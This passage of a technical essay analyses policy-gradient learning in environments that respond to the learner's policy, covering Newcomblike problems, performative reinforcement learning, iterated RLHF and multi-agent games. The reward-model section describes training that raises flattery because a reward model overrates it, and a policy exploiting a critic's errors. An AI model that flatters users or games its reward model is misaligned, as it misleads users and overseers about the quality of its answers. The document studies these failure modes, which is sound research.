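The average is −0.25, while the slope of J is +2.25. For any p, the expected update is −p(1 − p), because taking both boxes always returns 1 more once the predictor has filled them. A policy that starts at p = 0.9 and follows this update exactly reaches p = 0.1 after about 27 time units, and its expected return falls from 9.1 to 1.9. J then keeps falling toward its minimum of 1. The update is the slope of a fixed function, −p, which is highest where J is lowest, as in Nota and Thomas's worst-policy example.

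If the predictor instead knows which action the policy will draw, the policy gets 10 whenever it takes one box and 1 whenever it takes both, so the expected update is 9p(1 − p), which is the true gradient. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary decision process, since the outcome depends only on the action. They consider a predictor that knows only the policy more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code may know its probabilities without being able to predict its random draws.

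The two predictors fill the box equally often at every p, and J is the same function for both. They differ only in how the box's contents correlate with the action. If the predictor bases its prediction on the actual action in a fraction k of episodes and draws independently in the rest, the expected update is (10k − 1)p(1 − p). Training therefore moves the policy toward taking one box if k is above 10% and toward taking both if k is below 10%, although J does not depend on k.

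### The missing term

The log-derivative trick sums the slopes of the log-probabilities of all the factors in an episode's probability. Here one of the environment's factors depends on θ. The box is full with probability p, so the log-probability of a full box has slope 1 − p and that of an empty box has slope −p. The ordinary update omits these slopes. Multiplying them by the rewards in the table gives 5, 0, 5.5 and −0.5, which average 2.5. Adding this to the ordinary update's −0.25 gives the correct slope, 2.25. When the predictor knows the action, the action alone determines what is in the box, so the ordinary update omits nothing.

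Using a larger batch, adding a baseline or reweighting old data would not reveal the missing term. Records from p = 0.5, reweighted to p = 0.9, give an average return of 5.1, but a policy at p = 0.9 would get 9.1. The weights correct how often each action appears in the records, but not how often the boxes were full, which was only half the time. A learner can no longer use the results of its own actions to work out what return a neighboring policy would get, because that policy would face a different environment.

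### Where value-based learners settle

Bell and colleagues call these settings Newcomblike decision processes and study value-based learners in them. Such a learner estimates the average return of each action in each state and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if its estimates become accurate and its choices become greedy, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose every action is among the best available in the environment that the policy itself produces. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner cannot settle on the best policy, which is to take only the opaque box.

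The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action. If it stops exploring, only the actions it still takes need to have equal values. Any policy that always takes the same action then qualifies, including always taking one box.

A learner may also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveler chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death chooses where to wait using the traveler's own probabilities. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is a coin toss. A learner that nearly always takes its highest-valued action can't keep to that policy. It favors one city until its estimates show that the other is safer, then switches. Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which a value-based learner with softmax choices almost surely fails to converge.

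In another of their examples, the learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses with the same probabilities as the learner. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Any policy that always makes the same choice is optimal, since every game is a draw, while playing all three equally often earns −3 on average. But against an opponent that always plays rock, paper looks better. In five runs, learners that mostly took their highest-valued action kept switching between choices, and each cycle took longer than the last.

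Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient learners to future work. For a single decision with a softmax policy, the ordinary update is zero when all the actions the policy takes have equal values, which is also the condition for a value-based learner that has stopped exploring. But the two kinds of learner can behave differently when those values differ. In Death in Damascus, with a reward of 10 for surviving and a probability p of staying, the expected reward is J = 20p(1 − p). Its slope in the policy parameter θ is 20(1 − 2p)p(1 − p). The ordinary expected update is half of that because it omits the predictor's response to changes in the policy. It still has the same sign as the slope, so training on the exact expected update converges to p = 1/2. The same kind of omission reverses the update in another problem.

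### Stable policies and optimal policies

Researchers call a model "performative" when it changes what it is meant to predict or control. *Performative Prediction* (2020) developed the idea for supervised learning and pointed out that reinforcement learning is already a case of it, because the policy determines which states and actions appear in the data. The policy gradient theorem accounts for that effect. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studied the case in which the policy also changes the rewards or the transition probabilities.

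Let F(θ, φ) be the expected return of the policy with parameters θ in the environment that the policy with parameters φ produces, so that J(θ) = F(θ, θ). The ordinary update uses the slope of F in the first argument only, as if the environment would stay the same, while the gradient of J includes the slopes in both arguments. In the box example, let p and q be the one-box probabilities of the policies with parameters θ and φ. Then F = 10q + 1 − p, which has slope −1 in p and 10 in q, so the slope of J with respect to the one-box probability is their sum, 9.

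Mandal and colleagues call a policy performatively stable if it is the best response to the environment it produces, and performatively optimal if it maximizes J. A learner that treats the environment produced by a stable policy as fixed cannot improve on that policy. In the box example, always taking both boxes is stable and earns 1, while always taking one box is optimal and earns 10.

Their own example has a smaller gap. A policy takes action a with probability p and action b otherwise, and the rewards are ½ − εp for a and ½ + εp for b. Action b is better whenever p is above zero, so the ordinary update pushes p down to zero, where both rewards are ½. But J = ½ + εp(1 − 2p), which peaks at p = ¼, so between p = 0 and p = ¼ the ordinary update moves p away from the peak. With ε = 0.2, the stable policy earns 0.5 and the optimal one earns 0.525.

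Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment's response changes smoothly with the policy and a penalty term is strong enough to keep each round's solution from moving too far. In each round, the learner finds the best policy for the current environment and deploys it, and the environment then responds. They proved a similar result for a learner that takes one gradient step per round. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) extended the retraining result to linear Markov decision processes, a standard model of tasks with many states.

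These guarantees concern stability, and a stable policy may be far from a peak of J. Chen and Huang (2025) point out in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that a stable policy need not even be a stationary point of J. In the box example, J rises by 9 per unit of p at the stable policy. Its slope in θ goes to zero there only because the logistic function is flat at its ends.

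A related mistake can occur when a program compares candidate policies directly. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.4 in the box example gains 0.1 if the box stays full half the time, but loses 0.9 once the predictor responds. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, measured how often such reversals happen in simulated games. In one set of tests on a small poker game, 2.5% of the updates that looked like improvements turned out to be harmful after one step of adaptation, and 51.7% after eight steps. In 51 of 90 decisions across three environments, none of the options that looked best before deployment was among the best afterward.

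### Estimating how the environment will respond

Recent methods try to recover the missing part of the gradient. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives a version of the policy gradient theorem with two added terms. One is the slope of the reward itself, and the other is the slope of the log-probability of each transition, weighted by its effect on the return. In the box example, the average reward for each action contains 10p, so the reward term is 10p(1 − p), the part the ordinary update leaves out.

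As printed, their theorem weights the transition term by the advantage of the action taken. The advantage does not depend on which state comes next, so the term would average to zero, as a baseline's contribution does. The weight has to depend on what happens after the transition. Their algorithm meets this requirement because it uses observed returns.

On a grid-world task, their method reached a return of about 18 after 1,000 iterations, while one of the methods designed to find stable policies stayed near 0. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result. For the softmax policies and family of environments they analyze in most detail, it allows a remaining shortfall of about R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward, and no policy can earn a total return above that amount. The method also needs the gradients of the environment's probabilities, whereas ordinary policy-gradient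 learning does not require a model of the environment.

Chen and Huang don't need those slopes because they try nearby policies and compare the return each one earns in the environment it produces. In the box example, policies at p = 0.45 and p = 0.55 would earn 5.05 and 5.95 on average, and dividing the difference by 0.1 gives the correct slope of 9 in p. Chen and Huang prove that their method comes close to the optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps if a bonus for random behavior is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. But every estimate requires deploying policies and waiting for the environment to react.

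Another approach is to learn a model of how the environment responds to the policy. Chen, Chen and Li (2024), in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, consider cases such as college admissions, where applicants study for whichever tests the college rewards. They train a classifier to predict what an applicant will do given how the policy would treat each possible test result. They can then differentiate through the classifier to estimate how applicants would respond to a change in policy. The method works with many policy parameters as long as applicants can change only a few things about themselves.

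*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, September 2026) considers a learner that draws one of several policies at random for each episode, in an environment whose response need not be smooth. Mandal's algorithm finds a mixture of policies that is locally stable under any response, with an error that shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds. For a single policy, local stability means that no small change would improve its return if the environment stayed as it is. The ordinary policy gradient aims for the same condition, so this is again a guarantee about F in its first argument. Mandal also constructed a task that has a locally stable mixture but no mixture that is close to stable against large changes.

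### When the response depends on the past

These results mostly assume that the environment responds fully to each new policy before the next update. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let each environment depend on the previous one as well as on the current policy, because the response can be gradual. Website users, for example, take time to change their habits.

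Suppose the predictor adjusts slowly, so that in each round its probability of filling the box moves halfway from the old value to p. One run reaches p = 0.5 when the box is still full 90% of the time, and earns 9.5 on average. Another reaches p = 0.5 when the box is full only 10% of the time, and earns 1.5. Both runs have the same θ, so the current return is not a function of θ alone.

If both runs hold p at 0.5, their returns move toward 5.5, which is J(0.5) from the original example. After five rounds they are about 5.63 and 5.38. Rank and colleagues prove that when the environment's dependence on its own past is weak enough, deploying one policy repeatedly leads to a limiting environment that does not depend on the starting point. The long-run return is then a fixed function of θ.

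Waiting for the environment to settle does not correct the update, because taking both boxes yields 1 more whether the box is full 90% or 10% of the time. The expected update is therefore always −p(1 − p). Rank and colleagues' methods also aim for stable policies. The method that performed best in their experiments retrains on data from several deployments, so it needs fewer new samples each time.

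### Reward models retrained on the policy's answers

Training a language model on human feedback can create an environment that responds to the policy. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that keeping the reward model fixed during this last stage makes the reward objective stationary.

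As the policy changes, it produces answers unlike those a fixed reward model was trained on, and the reward model may overrate some of them. One remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model.

Suppose a policy gives a flattering answer with probability p and a plain one otherwise. People would rate the flattering answer 0.4 and the plain one 0.7. The first reward model, trained on few flattering answers, scores the plain answer correctly but gives the flattering one 0.9. The first objective is therefore J₁ = 0.7 + 0.2p, and training increases flattery. After retraining on the new answers, the reward model scores flattery correctly at 0.4, and the second objective is J₂ = 0.7 − 0.3p. At p = 0.8, the same policy scores 0.86 under J₁ and 0.46 under J₂. The objective is a fixed function of p between retrainings, but its gradient at p = 0.8 is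 0.2 in the first round and −0.3 in the second.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this procedure in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They describe it as widely used in industry. Their experiment simulated the human judgments with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most settings used eight random seeds. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions and the 7-billion-parameter model compared the answers. They then trained a new, small reward model on the comparisons and trained the policy on that model's scores for 6,000 steps.

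Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results. The gap between the small model's scores and the large model's generally narrowed with each round, but some of it remained after four rounds, and most methods improved little after the third. Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of starting each round. Returning to the original policy was reliable, while other choices often failed to undo bad behavior learned in early rounds. In some versions the starting policy is also the reference model for the KL penalty, so changing the starting policy changes the objective.

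If each new reward model starts from the same initial model and uses only the latest comparisons, the next objective depends on the latest policy and on random variation in the sample. This closely resembles the repeated retraining that Mandal and colleagues studied. When comparisons accumulate, the objective depends on the earlier policies too. Accumulation can still make the objective more stable if it gives the reward model enough evidence about every kind of answer. In the flattery example, a model that had learned both correct scores would not change at the next retraining. A model trained only on recent answers could lose the correct score for flattery once the policy stopped producing it, and then reward it again.

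*Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) describes a similar condition for an agent that refits its world model to its own experience. The next objective generally depends on the policy that collected the data, unless the model can represent the true environment, the agent can identify each state exactly, and every policy it deploys visits all the relevant states. When all three conditions hold, the policy affects only how often the agent sees each transition, so refitting always leads to the same model.

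Some programs update the learned score much more often. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) trains a policy on a critic's predictions of whether a checker will accept an answer. With a frozen critic, the policy learned to exploit the critic's errors within a few hundred updates, even when the critic had more initial training. Refitting the critic after every policy update kept its predictions realistic on an arithmetic puzzle. The function the policy climbs therefore changes at every step, but the checker's rule does not, so the true success rate remains a fixed function of θ. Wolf and colleagues' large reward model is also fixed, so the average score it would give is a fixed function of θ too, and their training likewise follows a series of learned substitutes for that function.

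### When the environment is another learner

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the choices match, and loses 1 otherwise. Let the first play heads with probability p = σ(θ) and the second with probability q = σ(φ). The first player's expected return is

J₁ = (2p − 1)(2q − 1),

and the second's is J₂ = −J₁. For any fixed φ, J₁ is an ordinary function of θ. If the second player usually plays tails, J₁ slopes toward tails, and if the second player switches to heads, the slope reverses.

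Suppose both players follow their own exact gradients at the same time. Starting from p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, they pass through these points in order and then return to the first:

| p | q | Update to θ | Update to φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.30 | 0 |

The first player has p = 0.5 in two rows, but its updates in those rows are opposite, so its update is not a function of θ alone.

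Treating the two players as one system with parameters (θ, φ) gives an update that is fixed at every point but is not the gradient of any function. The update to θ changes with φ at the rate 4p(1 − p)q(1 − q), and the update to φ changes with θ at minus that rate, so the symmetry test fails everywhere. With exact gradients in continuous time, 1/(p(1 − p)) + 1/(q(1 − q)) stays constant, so the players keep circling the even policy without converging to it. With finite steps, they spiral outward. At a step size of 1, each joint step near the even policy moves them about 3% farther from it.

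Over a full cycle, each player chooses heads half the time on average. Average play can behave better than the current policies. In fictitious play, each player responds to how often the other has chosen each action in the past. Bell and colleagues recount that Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games, and that Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it can fail to converge in other games.

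Whether the first player has a fixed objective depends on how the second player responds. If the second player stops learning at q = 0.2, J₁ is a fixed function of θ and training moves toward tails. If the second player always plays the best reply to the current p, J₁ = −|2p − 1|, which is also fixed and peaks at p = 0.5. The ordinary update still uses the correct gradient on either side of that peak, because the best reply is tails for every p above 0.5 and heads for every p below it, so a small change in p does not change the reply.

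In self-play, one model often plays both sides with the same θ. Its opponent is then a fixed function of θ, so J exists, but it may be constant. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, every policy has an expected return of zero against a copy of itself. Suppose the policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. If training credits only one side's actions, the expected updates to the parameters for rock, paper and scissors are 0, +0.0625 and −0.0625, so the policy moves toward paper even though J is zero everywhere. When all three moves are equally likely, raising the paper parameter lowers the update to the rock parameter, but raising the rock parameter increases the update to the paper parameter. The update therefore fails the symmetry test, so it is not the gradient of J or of any other function.

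A second learner does not always cause rotation. Suppose that in the commuter's two-step task one learner chooses at the front door and another at the station, and both earn p₁p₂. When the second learner's probability of taking the express rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the first learner's slope at p₁ = 0.5 rises from 0.125 to 0.225. Each learner's objective changes as the other learns, but together they follow the gradient of p₁p₂, which is a fixed function of both learners' parameters.

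Such a task can still be hard to learn. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) gave two agents separate doors and a single key. Each agent earned a reward for opening its own door, and both earned a larger reward if both doors opened. For that to happen, the first agent had to leave the key for the other. Malenfant and Richards note that the value of the shared reward to each agent depends on the other's changing policy. In the basic version of the task, every algorithm they tested earned the shared reward less often than agents acting at random.

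Games with partly different rewards can also have a common objective. In a potential game, when one player alone changes policy, a shared potential function changes by exactly as much as that player's return, so the players' combined update is the gradient of that function. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) adds an environment that responds to the players' policies. It proves that players who each follow their own policy gradient come close to a stable equilibrium at some point in training, up to an additional error term. But the potential function here changes with the deployed policies, and the equilibrium is stable only in the sense that no player could gain by changing policy if the environment stayed as it is.
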